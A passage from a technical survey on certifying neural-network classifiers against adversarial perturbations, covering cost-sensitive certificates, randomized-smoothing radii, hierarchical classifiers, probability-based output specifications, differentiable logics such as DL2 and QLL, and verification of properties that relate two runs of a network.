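A harmful pair adds almost nothing to this term when its bound is large and positive, but it adds a lot, in proportion to its cost, when the bound is negative. Harmless pairs don't appear in the term, so the network can leave them unprotected. Zhang and Evans chose α by validation, keeping the overall classification error below 4% on MNIST and 35% on CIFAR-10.

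The table gives the share of images without a certificate, counting only classes that have a harmful label. "Ordinary" is a network trained with Wong and Kolter's method to resist every confusion. The radius, which is the most any coordinate may change, is 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Harmful confusion | Ordinary | Cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST: any other digit read as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
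| MNIST: an odd digit read as any other digit | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| CIFAR-10: frog as bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10: dog as anything else | 57.20% | 28.90% |
| CIFAR-10: vehicle as animal | 12.07% | 8.00% |

The improvement is largest when few pairs are harmful. On CIFAR-10 the networks also became more accurate on unaltered images. The ordinary network misclassified 31.80% of them, and the one trained to protect against frogs being classified as birds misclassified 27.88%. Protecting against confusions that this matrix excludes had evidently reduced the ordinary network's accuracy.

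For matrices with unequal costs, Zhang and Evans report the robust cost, which is the sum of the costs of all harmful labels that the bounds can't exclude for an image. In one test, loosely modelled on a cheque forger, reading digit *i* as a larger digit *j* costs (*j* − *i*)². The average robust cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947. This measure can exceed the damage of any single attack. If the bounds can exclude neither 8 nor 9 for an image of a 0, the robust cost is 64 + 81 = 145, but the attacker obtains only one label, so the damage is at most 81.

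Zhang and Evans acknowledge that their method works only for small networks and simple attacks, because the bounds it relies on don't scale further.

### Replacing the runner-up with the worst harmful rival

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, apply cost matrices to larger networks. The standard smoothing radius depends on the probability *p_A* of the winning label and the probability of the runner-up. If the runner-up is a harmless label, it doesn't matter whether it wins. Xin and colleagues replace it with the most probable harmful label, which gives the *group-wise radius*

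*R*_group = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − Φ⁻¹(the largest *p_t* among *t* in *H*(*y*))).

The *pairwise radius* *R*_pair(*t*) uses one harmful label *t* in place of the largest. Both radii are zero by definition if the vote misclassifies the unaltered image. Within the group-wise radius, the original winner still has more votes than every harmful label, so none of them can win, although a harmless label may.

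These radii are never smaller than the standard one. The three formulas differ only in the probability they subtract. The largest probability among all rivals is at least as large as the largest among the harmful ones, which is at least as large as that of any single harmful label. Since Φ⁻¹ is increasing, the radii are in the reverse order. The standard and group-wise radii are equal when the runner-up is harmful.

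Suppose that the app receives a photograph of a death cap, and the noisy copies give "death cap" a probability of 0.50, "destroying angel" 0.40 and "field mushroom" 0.05, with the rest spread over other poisonous species. The standard radius is

(σ/2) × (0 + 0.253) = 0.127σ,

and the group-wise radius is

(σ/2) × (0 + 1.645) = 0.822σ,

more than six times as large. Between the two distances an attacker may be able to turn one deadly species into the other, but can't make the app call the mushroom edible.

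Xin and colleagues call their certificate tight, but the same probabilities support a larger radius. The group-wise radius, like the single-member proof of group containment, relies on one label beating the harmful one. "Death cap" and "destroying angel" have a combined probability of 0.90. After a perturbation of length *r*, their combined probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.90) − *r*/σ), and the stronger of the two has at least half of that. "Field mushroom" can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) + *r*/σ), which stays below that half until *r* reaches about 1.09σ. The group-wise radius is therefore valid but cautious, because by the time "field mushroom" could match "death cap", "destroying angel" would have a higher probability than either.

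### The larger of two estimates

Xin and colleagues estimate the radius from noisy copies in two ways. The standard estimate substitutes a lower bound on *p_A*, with error probability α, into the formula σΦ⁻¹(*p_A*). The cost-sensitive estimate uses a stricter lower bound on *p_A*, with error probability α/2, and divides the other α/2 equally among upper bounds for the harmful labels. The algorithm returns the larger of the two radii, or abstains if neither is positive.

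In the mushroom example, the standard estimate gives nothing because "death cap" doesn't have more than half of the votes. With 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, the cost-sensitive estimate gives about 0.80σ, close to the exact 0.82σ. The standard estimate can be larger when a harmful runner-up has nearly all the remaining votes. For an ordinary smoothed network and photographs of cats, this happened in 0.9% of cases with one harmful label and 22.1% with nine.

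Xin and colleagues prove that each estimate is wrong with probability at most α, but the algorithm returns the larger one, which is wrong if either is. The stricter bound on *p_A* can fail only when the looser one also fails, so the total error probability is at most α + α/2, or 0.0015 for α = 0.001. Using the stricter lower bound in both estimates would reduce the total to at most α.

The printed algorithm also doesn't check whether the label it returns is itself harmful. If the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a death cap image "field mushroom", the standard estimate is positive, so the algorithm returns "field mushroom" with a positive radius. This doesn't affect the experiments, because they count a misclassified image as having a radius of zero.

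### Training for the costs

The new radii apply to any smoothed classifier, but Xin and colleagues also propose a training method, Margin-CS, to enlarge them. It adds a penalty to the cross-entropy on noisy images whenever a radius is positive but below a target. The target is 16 for images from sensitive classes, those with at least one harmful label, and 4 for other images. The penalty for each harmful pair is multiplied by that pair's cost. A count of votes has no useful gradient, so training instead uses the network's average output probabilities over the noisy copies.

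For σ = 0.5, the table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images from the sensitive classes that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius above 0.5. "Reweighted" refers to existing training methods that give more weight to images from those classes.

| Training | Cat as anything else | Cat as bird, deer or dog | Cat as dog | Bird or deer as anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 22.3% | 33.6% | 50.4% | 29.3% |
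| Best ordinary method | 27.3% | 45.2% | 58.0% | 30.2% |
| Best reweighted method | 53.5% | 75.3% | 80.4% | 43.3% |
| Margin-CS | 54.8% | 80.4% | 92.4% | 46.8% |

Training in the first row ignores the costs, so that row shows the effect of the criterion alone. Protecting cats only from the label "dog", instead of from all nine other labels, more than doubles the certified share. The remaining 42 points in that column come from training. Reweighting already provides most of the benefit of training, and Margin-CS adds only about one point to it in the first column.

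Xin and colleagues also publish a robust cost for each network, but these figures don't fit their definition, so the certified shares are safer to compare. With a single harmful pair, the robust cost should be proportional to the uncertified share. But for cats labelled as dogs, noise-only training leaves 49.6% uncertified and has a robust cost of 0.18, while another ordinary method leaves 42.0% uncertified and has a robust cost of 0.39.

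In a direct comparison on one harmful pair at a radius of 0.25, Zhang and Evans's method certified 92.4% and Margin-CS 93.5%. Overall accuracy differed more, at 61.2% for the older method and 80.9% for Margin-CS. However, Margin-CS does not provide deterministic certificates, as the older method does.

Margin-CS also works on ImageNet. For photographs of street signs, its certified share was 84%, compared with 70% for the best ordinary method, but overall accuracy fell from 57.1% to 53.4%. For traffic lights, a reweighted method reached 78% and Margin-CS 76%. The validation set has only 50 images per class, so small differences mean little.

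### What a zero in the matrix permits

Average accuracy can hide how a network achieves these gains. When every confusion of a cat was treated as harmful, Margin-CS misclassified 11.1% of unaltered photographs of cats, compared with 40.1% for MACER, an ordinary method that also enlarges the certified radius. Part of this gain came from answering "cat" more often. Margin-CS labelled 44.3% of dogs "cat", compared with 13.6% for MACER, and misclassified more than half of the dogs in total.

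The cost matrix allowed this because its entry for mistaking a dog for a cat was zero. Xin and colleagues consider the change acceptable in this setting but suggest more balanced training as future work. A designer who sets an entry to zero should expect training to make that confusion more common. The size of the effect depends on the weight given to the radius penalties. Raising that weight from 1 to 6 increased the certified share of cats from 22% to 81% but cut overall accuracy from 69% to 58%.

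The same trade-off matters more in medicine. Xin and colleagues classified HAM10k images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and weighted a missed malignancy ten times as heavily as a false alarm. With two classes, each class has only one rival, and both errors have nonzero weight, so the group-wise radius equals the standard one and any improvement must come from training. The certified share, which apparently counts only malignant lesions, rose from 21.1% with the best ordinary method to 34.4%. The share of malignant lesions that the vote classified correctly without an attack rose from 25.0% to 41.3%.

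Accuracy stayed at about 83%, but a program that always answered "benign" would do about as well, because the published precision and recall imply that about 17% of the images were malignant. Even the best network missed 59% of the malignant lesions before any attack, and a robustness certificate cannot correct those errors.

### When nobody knows the true class

Leino and Fredrikson's objection to top-*k* certificates also applies here, because *H*(*y*) depends on the true class *y*, which the mushroom app doesn't have. Replacing *H*(*y*) with the harmful labels of the predicted class fails in the most dangerous case. If the app answers "field mushroom", *H*(field mushroom) is empty, so there is nothing to exclude, although the mushroom may be a death cap.

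The app should use the column for its answer instead of the row. Let *K*(*c*) be the set of true classes for which the answer *c* would be harmful. For "field mushroom", these are the two deadly species. The app then certifies that no photograph within the radius receives a label from *K*(*c*). If an attacker altered the photograph by less than this radius, and the app would have classified the original correctly, then the original's true class isn't in *K*(*c*), so the answer *c* isn't harmful.

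The calculation is the same, with *K*(*c*) in place of *H*(*y*). If "field mushroom" has a probability of 0.50, another edible species 0.40 and "death cap" 0.05, and no other deadly species has a higher probability than "death cap", the radius is again 0.82σ. An answer needs a certificate only if it could hurt someone. If the app answers "death cap", the column contains no positive entries, so no certificate is needed. When the matrix is symmetric, the row and the column contain the same classes, so it doesn't matter which is used.

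The assumption that the app classifies the original photograph correctly is essential, because a certificate can also hold around a misclassified one. A system without access to the true class can certify that no small change caused a harmful answer, but it cannot certify that the answer is harmless.

### Large radii between unlike classes, small ones between like classes

A cost matrix sorts confusions by harm but uses the same radius for all of them. In *Adaptive Verifiable Training Using Pairwise Class Similarity*, Wang, Eykholt and colleagues (2020) vary the radius, requiring a large one between dissimilar classes and a small one, or none, between similar classes. They argue that certified training performs badly on complex images partly because it tries to separate similar classes, such as cats and dogs, at a radius where the verifier's estimates of their perturbation balls overlap.

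If the designer has no groups in mind, a clustering algorithm finds them. It takes the final-layer weights of a conventionally trained network, one set of weights per class, and repeatedly merges the closest clusters until only one is left. The last two clusters to be merged are the most dissimilar groups. On CIFAR-10, these were the four vehicle classes and the six animal classes.

Wang and colleagues then use the groups in two ways. *Inter-group robustness prioritisation* trains one network with two loss terms. The first requires the true label to score higher than every class outside its group throughout a large ball, and the second requires it to score higher than the other classes in its group throughout a small ball. The *neural decision tree* uses a separate network at each branching point. The first network decides between vehicles and animals, and later ones decide between smaller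 groups until one class remains. Each network can have its own radius.

The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255 between vehicles and animals. The prioritised network and the second tree have no robustness requirement within the groups. CROWN-IBP, the baseline, trains a network to be robust between all classes at one radius.

| Method | Wrong class | Wrong group | Group not certified |
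|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 57.10% | 13.77% | 24.60% |
| Prioritisation | 43.66% | 9.47% | 25.32% |
| Tree, every network robust | 58.75% | 11.66% | 20.28% |
| Tree, only the first network robust | 26.21% | 11.66% | 20.28% |

The last tree misclassifies less than half as many unaltered images as the baseline and has more certificates for the group. But its exact labels have no protection, and an attacker can probably make it label most cats as dogs. A tree that also required a radius of 2/255 within the larger subgroups misclassified 36.79% of unaltered images, so moderate protection inside the groups lowered accuracy by about 11 points.

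Some of the tree's advantage in the last column may come from how the property was proved. The tree's first network decides directly between two groups. If Wang and colleagues tested the single networks with the same margins they used in training, they required the true label itself to score higher than every label outside its group, which is stricter than group containment.

Trees with many levels accumulate errors. On CIFAR-100, a full seven-level tree misclassified 86.67% of the images, compared with 68.98% for CROWN-IBP. Replacing everything below the first split with one ordinary classifier per branch reduced the tree's error rate to 42.66%. Both trees left 28.70% of the images without a certificate for the group, because they use the same first network.

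Similarity is only a rough guide to harm. Wang and colleagues point out that confusing two speed limits matters less than mistaking a speed limit for a stop sign, which might make a car halt suddenly. But a death cap is dangerous to foragers because it resembles edible mushrooms. Clustering by appearance could put death caps and edible species in one group and give the smallest radius to a fatal confusion. In such cases the designer should supply the groups, which the method also allows.

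### Choosing the group first

Before these trees were developed, Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, built classifiers in which a first network selects a group and a second chooses a label within it. An attacker can succeed by misleading either network, so the certified radius of the whole system is the smaller of their two radii.

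Chandrasekaran and colleagues avoided this problem for German road signs by giving the first network a different sensor, LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. The network recognised a sign's shape correctly 98.01% of the time. Stickers don't change a sign's shape, so attacks on the camera image don't affect the group. For triangular signs at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 50.67% to 58.94%. But the certificate covers only the camera. When the researchers shifted the LiDAR points directly, the first network predicted a circle in 91% of attempts. They estimate that this would require changes of about 3 centimetres in depth, which people could probably see.

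The reported radii may also be too large. To obtain the second network without retraining, Chandrasekaran and colleagues discard the probabilities of labels outside the group and rescale the rest to add up to 1. Discarding those probabilities is sound, and gives the group-wise radius with the other members of the group as the harmful labels. The problem is the rescaling, which is unsound if it applies to the shares of the vote, as their explanation suggests. For example, if two members have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30, the tight radius is 0.136σ, but after rescaling to 0.57 and 0.43, the formula gives 0.18σ.

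The results for identifying speakers by voice are also hard to accept as certificates. The first network classified speakers as male or female, and at σ = 0.025 the average radius for female speakers rose from 0.123 to 0.255, about ten times σ. Even 100,000 noisy copies that all received the same label would support a radius of only 3.8σ at the usual confidence level.

Results under actual attacks are mixed. On CIFAR-10, Chandrasekaran and colleagues first separated living from non-living things, and accuracy under attack rose from 38.77% to 45.46%. On MNIST, where clustering produced two groups of digits, it fell from 87.13% to 84.72%. In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) trained one coarse classifier and several fine ones for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They report that this design was better than a single network trained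 end to end at resisting attacks that cross a group boundary, such as making a pedestrian look like a car.

*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) reports the opposite for overall robustness. Simple attacks on each stage separately were enough to make a two-stage system less robust than the corresponding single classifier. The first stage's robustness depended on how the classes were grouped. It was fairly robust when it separated animals from objects. When it separated the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, which puts cats and dogs in different groups, attacking it could be more effective than attacking the second stage.

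## Constraining the probability given to a group of classes

Every certificate so far concerns which label gets the highest probability. None distinguishes a network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.35 and "truck" 0.33 from one that gives "cat" 0.99. The difference matters for a system that uses the probabilities themselves, such as a car that brakes harder the more likely an obstacle is to be a person.

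### Limiting the expected distance from the true label

Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, start from a distance *d(i, j)* between labels, which is small for cat and dog, large for cat and truck, and zero between a label and itself. If *P(j|x)* is the probability that the network gives label *j* on input *x*, and *i* is the true label, the expected distance is

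the sum over *j* of *d(i, j)* × *P(j|x)*.

The specification requires this sum to stay at or below a limit *b* throughout the perturbation ball. The distances work like the entries of a cost matrix, except that each wrong label counts in proportion to its probability.

The softmax function computes the probability of class *j* by dividing exp(*s_j*) by the sum of exp(*s_k*) over all classes *k*. Verifiers can bound a difference or weighted average of scores directly because these are linear, but the softmax is not. For example, if there are two classes and both scores are 0, raising one class's score to 1 increases its probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising the score from 1 to 2 adds only 0.15. Each probability also depends on all the scores, so a verifier can't treat the classes separately.

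Multiplying both sides by the softmax's denominator, which is always positive, removes the division:

the sum over *j* of (*d(i, j)* − *b*) × exp(*s_j*) ≤ 0.

To handle the exponentials, Qin and colleagues replace each exp(*s_j*) with a new variable. Bound propagation gives an interval for each score, and the variable may take any value between the exponential curve on that interval and the straight line above it that joins its endpoints. They describe the curve by its tangents and each ReLU by its enclosing triangle, so all the constraints are linear. A linear program then finds the largest value the sum can take under these constraints. If this value isn't positive, the specification holds.

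The straight line can be far above the exponential. For a score between 0 and 2, the exponential at the midpoint is 2.7 and the line is at 4.2. For a score between 0 and 4, the values are 7.4 and 27.8. Only labels whose distance exceeds *b* cause this problem, because the others have negative coefficients and the program pushes their variables down towards the curve. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) later gave convex bounds on the softmax itself.

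### What the proofs covered

For CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues took the distances between classes from WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. Cat and dog are 0.13 apart, and cat and truck are 0.28 apart. The researchers set the limit at 0.23, which separates confusing two animals or two vehicles from confusing an animal with a vehicle, because distances are at most 0.22 within each group and at least 0.26 between them.

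Their network had 860,000 parameters, and the linear program took 3 to 10 seconds per image. At every radius up to 6/255, the share of images with a proof differed by less than 0.9 percentage points from the share on which a gradient-based attack, restarted 20 times, found no violation. The relaxation therefore left very few images without a proof when they satisfied the property.

Qin and colleagues also compared two networks that they report had similar accuracy. The method verified 93.5% of the images for the first network and 84.3% for the second. When they blended photographs of an aeroplane, a ship and a truck, the second network labelled more of the blends as animals. They conclude that verification can reveal failures that accuracy tests miss.

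However, the limit of 0.23 is easy to meet. A classifier that ignored its input and gave each of the ten classes a probability of 0.10 would have an expected distance between 0.19 and 0.225, depending on the true class. It would satisfy the specification on every image at every radius, which neither real network did. A network can therefore raise its verified share just by becoming less sure of its answers. The more verifiable network was trained with the heavier penalty for non-robust predictions, and such a penalty may well make a network less sure.

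The same approach works for other nonlinear requirements on outputs. One applies to a network that predicts the next state of a swinging pendulum. Because of friction, the pendulum's energy must never increase, and energy is a quadratic function of the state. At a radius of 0.02, an exhaustive search found that the requirement held for 73.98% of the test states, and the relaxation proved it for 70.00%. At a radius of 0.06, the gap between the two was 22 points. Another requirement limits the expected error when a program adds two handwritten digits. For a radius of 6/255, Qin and colleagues report a gap between proof and attack of about 13 points in the main text but 19.9 in the appendix, apparently for the same network.

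### A small distance can hide the wrong group

An output can satisfy the limit on expected distance but violate group containment, or the reverse. For example, with a photograph of a cat and a limit of 0.23, the WordNet distance from "cat" is 0.28 for all four vehicles and 0.21 for "deer".

| Probabilities | Expected distance | Within the limit? | Prediction | An animal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck 0.80, cat 0.20 | 0.224 | Yes | Truck | No |
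| Deer 0.28, each vehicle 0.18 | 0.260 | No | Deer | Yes |
| Deer 1.00 | 0.210 | Yes | Deer | Yes |

In the first row, the network gives "truck" a high probability for an image of a cat, yet the output satisfies the specification because the 0.20 for "cat" brings the average below the limit. A system that returns the most probable label still always answers "truck", so the lower average helps only a system that picks its answer at random according to the probabilities.

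With these distances, no limit on the expected distance matches group containment. Lowering the limit to 0.13 would prevent any vehicle from having the highest probability for a photograph of a cat, because even a three-way tie between "truck", "cat" and "dog" has an expected distance of 0.137. But it would also reject the third row, which group containment accepts.

A simpler distance *d* is 0 inside the right group and 1 outside it, which makes the expected distance equal to the total probability outside the group. For a group of *m* classes, keeping this total below 1/(*m* + 1) guarantees that the most probable label is in the group, by the same counting argument as for votes under randomized smoothing. For the six animals, the limit would be 1/7. The method of Qin and colleagues accepts any distances, so it could also prove this property, but they did not try it.

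### Training a superclass to receive all or nothing

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, constrain the probability of a group during training instead. DL2 is a system that turns logical constraints into loss functions. In one experiment they applied it to the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100. Let *p_g* be the total probability of the five classes in superclass *g*. The constraint is that

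for every superclass *g*, *p_g* < η or *p_g* > 1 − η,

where η is a small number. The network may hesitate between "boy" and "man", which are both in the superclass of people, but it shouldn't hesitate between "boy" and "bicycle".

The constraint has this meaning only if η is below 1/20. Otherwise a network could satisfy it, or come arbitrarily close, by giving all 20 superclasses the same probability. When η is below 1/20, the superclass probabilities can't all be under η because they add up to 1, so exactly one must exceed 1 − η.

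DL2 builds the loss from a few rules. The comparison *a* ≤ *b* becomes max(*a* − *b*, 0), which is zero if the comparison holds and otherwise measures how badly it fails. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of nonnegative terms is zero only if every term is. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero as soon as one factor is. A strict inequality adds a penalty when the two sides are exactly equal. Apart from that penalty, the loss for the superclass constraint is

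the sum over *g* of max(*p_g* − η, 0) × max(1 − η − *p_g*, 0).

Suppose η is 0.01 and the network assigns a probability of 0.60 to people and 0.40 to trees. Each of the two superclasses contributes 0.59 × 0.39, for a total loss of 0.46. The loss falls to 0.075 when the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and to zero when they are 0.995 and 0.005. When a superclass's probability is between η and 1 − η, its term pushes that probability up if it is above one half and down if it is below. Training on this loss therefore strengthens the network's current prediction, whether or not it is correct.

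The constraint doesn't use the true label, so it also applies to unlabelled images. Fischer and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training images into 20% with labels, 60% without and 20% for validation. They trained one network on the labelled images alone, and another on the labelled images while also applying the constraint to the unlabelled ones.

| Training | Correct label | Constraint satisfied |
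|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 45.20% | 74.80% |
| With the superclass constraint | 47.40% | 90.85% |

The constraint did not lower accuracy here, although the second network also had three times as many additional images to learn from, which may explain part of its gain. The last column doesn't measure correctness. Only 47.40% of the labels were right, so at least 43% of the test images satisfied the constraint with a wrong label. Fischer and colleagues say that DL2 can make errors less severe, so that a network mistakes a boy for a man instead of a bicycle, but these figures don't show how many wrong labels were in the right superclass.

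Training a network to satisfy a constraint around each image, and not only at the image itself, can lower accuracy more and take longer. On CIFAR-10, Fischer and colleagues required a network to score a photograph of a car higher for "truck" than for "dog", along with four similar rules. When the rules had to hold only for the photographs themselves, training on them raised the share of photographs that satisfied them from 93.67% to 99.68%, and accuracy barely changed. When the rules had to hold in a ball around each photograph, the share rose from 50.47% to 99.42%, but accuracy fell from 91.89% to 88.99% and each pass through the training data took about ten times as long.

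Later work reused the superclass constraint. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) requires each superclass to have a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, which a softmax with finite scores can approach but never reach. *MultiplexNet* (2021) builds the constraint into the network, which produces a constrained output for each superclass and learns the probability of choosing each output.

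### Why a low loss is not a certificate

Fischer and colleagues prove that their loss is zero exactly when the constraint holds, but the theorem applies to one input at a time. A loss of zero on every training image therefore doesn't guarantee that the constraint holds on other images. Even without an attacker, the trained CIFAR-100 network violated the superclass constraint on 9% of the test images.

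For constraints on a whole ball, DL2 alternates between searching the ball for an input that violates the constraint and adjusting the network's weights to reduce the loss at that input. The search uses projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient in small steps and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. The search may miss a violation, and then the training has nothing to correct and the constraint appears to hold.

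No ordinary softmax classifier that recognises more than one superclass can satisfy the superclass constraint on every possible input. Its probabilities change continuously as one image gradually turns into another, so somewhere between a photograph of a girl and one of an oak, the probability of "people" must pass through the middle range that the constraint forbids.

If a verifier proved that the constraint held throughout a perturbation ball, the same continuity would ensure that the dominant superclass was the same everywhere in the ball. With η below 1/20, the most probable label always belongs to the dominant superclass, so the proof would also establish group containment without anyone naming the group beforehand. Fischer and colleagues did not attempt such a proof.

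### Differentiable logics since DL2

DL2 is an early example of a differentiable logic. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a formal language for writing specifications, together with a rule that translates each specification into a loss function. Some versions use fuzzy logic, in which the truth of a statement is a value between 0 and 1. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) tested several differentiable logics on a group constraint for German traffic signs. Every logic made the network satisfy the constraint more often but slightly reduced its accuracy. DL2 did a little better than the fuzzy logics, with 88.16% accuracy and the constraint satisfied on 77.25% of the images.

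In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) combined differentiable logics with adversarial training, as a step towards networks that a verifier can check. They tried the framework on a drone controller.

The following year, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, proposed a new logic, QLL, and ran a verifier on the trained networks. They argue that DL2 gives too little guidance once a constraint holds. Its loss is then zero whether the constraint holds comfortably or only just, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. In QLL, a satisfied comparison has a negative value that shows how much room is left. "And" combines two values *a* and *b* as

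(1/*p*) × log(exp(*pa*) + exp(*pb*)),

a smooth approximation to the larger of the two, which becomes more exact as *p* grows. If two comparisons have the values −3 and −0.1 and *p* is 1, about 95% of the gradient goes to the second, which is closer to failing. DL2 would give both comparisons a loss of zero.

### A group constraint with a verifier afterwards

One test used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures in ten classes. For a picture of clothing, the true class must score at least as high as each of the three types of footwear. For footwear, it must score at least as high as each of five types of clothing. Each coordinate of the input could change by up to 0.1. After training, Flinkow and colleagues ran Marabou, a verifier that Katz and others developed after Reluplex, with a limit of 30 seconds per picture. The table gives averages over five training runs, and its STL and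 QLL rows show the settings with the most proofs. STL is a logic originally designed for signals that change over time.

| Training | Accuracy | Own attack finds no violation | QLL attack finds no violation | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 87.4% | – | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 61.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| STL | 87.0% | 99.8% | 58.3% | 28.4% | 34.4% |
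| QLL | 84.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 97.4% | 2.0% |

The DL2 row shows that a search for violations can make a network look much safer than it is. An attack guided by DL2's own loss failed on 99.8% of the pictures, but Marabou found violations on about 32% of the pictures it examined, and an attack guided by QLL's loss found them on 38% of the test set. Slow or imprecise verification therefore explains only part of the difference between 99.8% and 31.0%.

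The search Flinkow and colleagues used may have put DL2 at a disadvantage. During training, they look for the input with the highest loss for the constraint itself, but DL2's loss is flat wherever the constraint holds. The original DL2 instead minimises the loss of the negated constraint, which usually still has a slope there. The results of the comparison may therefore depend as much on the search as on the logic.

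Some of the proofs are also trivial, because the constraint places no requirement on pictures of trousers or bags, which make up a fifth of the dataset. Without training on the constraint, it held on exactly 19.0% of the pictures in all five runs, probably because these were the trousers and bags in the sample. DL2 raised this share by 12 percentage points and QLL by 78.

The property is stricter than group containment because the true class itself must get a higher probability than the other group, but it is also looser because it allows the network to predict "bag" for a picture of a coat.

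QLL did less well on a constraint for photographs of dice, which requires a network to report exactly one of each pair of opposite faces. Marabou proved the constraint for 14.7% of the test photographs with QLL, 10.6% with STL and 3.2% with DL2. There were only 68 test photographs, and the results varied widely between runs. QLL and STL tied at 93.4% on an MNIST constraint that requires the true digit's score to stay above a fixed threshold, although Flinkow and colleagues claim a substantial lead for QLL on every constraint.

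They describe the experiments as demonstrations that don't reflect real applications. The Fashion-MNIST network has two convolutional layers, with four and eight channels, and is far smaller than the VGG-16 network that Fischer and colleagues trained on the superclasses. Even so, verifying all the networks in the study took almost nine days.

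## Properties that relate several runs of a network

An adaptive cruise control shouldn't brake hard at one distance reading and accelerate at an almost identical one. This requirement compares two outputs for every pair of similar readings, so properties that compare a single output with something fixed in advance, such as a label, a group or a probability limit, can't express it.

Fukuda and colleagues state the requirement as global robustness over a region Ω of possible inputs:

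for every *x* and *x′* in Ω, if no coordinate of *x* differs from that of *x′* by more than ε, then |*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x′*)| ≤ δ.

Here *s* is one chosen output of the network, such as the acceleration. A proof has to cover all pairs, so a verifier has to search a space with twice as many dimensions.

### Turning two runs into one network

To check a property of two runs with an ordinary verifier, an engineer first merges two copies of the network into one larger network, a construction called self-composition. The property then becomes an ordinary property of one run of the larger network. The drawback is that self-composition doubles the number of ReLUs, from 300 to 600 for an ACAS Xu network.

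The verifier also needs a specification of which pairs to consider and what to check. Boetius and Leue encode both in small auxiliary networks, which they build by hand rather than train. For global robustness, the network in front of the two copies receives an input *x* and a shift whose coordinates lie between −ε and ε. It passes *x* to one copy and the shifted input *x′* to the other, after moving any coordinate outside Ω back to the edge. The network behind the copies computes δ − |*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x′*)|, which is negative exactly when the pair violates the property. Both networks need only additions and ReLUs, because the larger of *a* and *b* equals ReLU(*a* − *b*) + *b*. Any verifier that accepts general computational graphs can then check whether the final output is always at least zero.

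The same construction works for other properties of two runs, but an encoding can easily express the wrong property. In Boetius and Leue's monotonicity example, one output must not increase when input *i* increases. As printed, their encoding also lets the two runs differ in every other input, so a network could satisfy it only if the output did not depend on any other input. To express ordinary monotonicity, the front network has to pass the same values of the other inputs to both copies.

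### Why separate bounds are loose

Suppose a ReLU receives a value between −1 and 1 in each of two runs, and the two values differ by at most 0.2. Its output lies between 0 and 1 in each run, so a verifier that bounds each run separately has to allow for an output of 1 in one run and 0 in the other, a difference of 1. But a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the true difference is at most 0.2. The verifier's bound on the difference is five times too large because it doesn't account for how close the inputs are.

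RaVeN, which Banerjee, Xu and Singh published in 2024, avoids this by bounding the differences between the runs as well as the individual values. As Fukuda and colleagues explain, it starts from the input differences, which lie between −ε and ε, and works through the network layer by layer. In a linear layer, the weights apply directly to the differences, and the constant terms cancel because they are the same in both runs.

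The ReLUs take more work. Let Δ*x* be the difference between a ReLU's two inputs and Δ*y* the difference between its outputs. If Δ*x* is positive, Δ*y* is somewhere between 0 and Δ*x*, depending on where the inputs lie relative to zero. If Δ*x* is negative, Δ*y* is between Δ*x* and 0. When Δ*x* can range from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, RaVeN encloses both cases between two straight lines:

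*l*(*u* − Δ*x*)/(*u* − *l*) ≤ Δ*y* ≤ *u*(Δ*x* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

With *l* = −0.2 and *u* = 0.2, the bounds are 0.5Δ*x* − 0.1 and 0.5Δ*x* + 0.1. They give the correct maximum of 0.2 but are loose in the middle. When Δ*x* is zero, the outputs are identical, but the bounds allow a difference of up to 0.1 in either direction. RaVeN also uses information about each run. The output difference is zero if the ReLU is inactive in both runs and Δ*x* if it is active in both.

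A made-up network with two ReLUs shows how the errors add up. It has one input *t* between −1 and 1 and computes ReLU(*t*) − ReLU(−*t*), which equals *t*. The table gives the largest output difference that each method allows when two inputs differ by at most 0.2.

| Method | One ReLU | Two ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Bound each run separately | 1 | 2 |
| Link the inputs, but relax each run separately | 0.6 | 1.1 |
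| Track the differences | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| True maximum | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the second row, the verifier constrains the inputs to be close together but replaces each ReLU in each run with its enclosing triangle. The two runs can then occupy different parts of the triangle, even with almost the same input. Tracking the differences is much better, but it still gives twice the true value for two ReLUs because it allows both output differences to reach their maximum at once. In reality, they always add up to the difference in *t*.

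### One perturbation for a whole batch

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that an attacker adds to many inputs to make the network misclassify as many of them as possible. For example, a sticker on a camera lens affects every picture the camera takes, so the attacker can't choose a new perturbation for each one.

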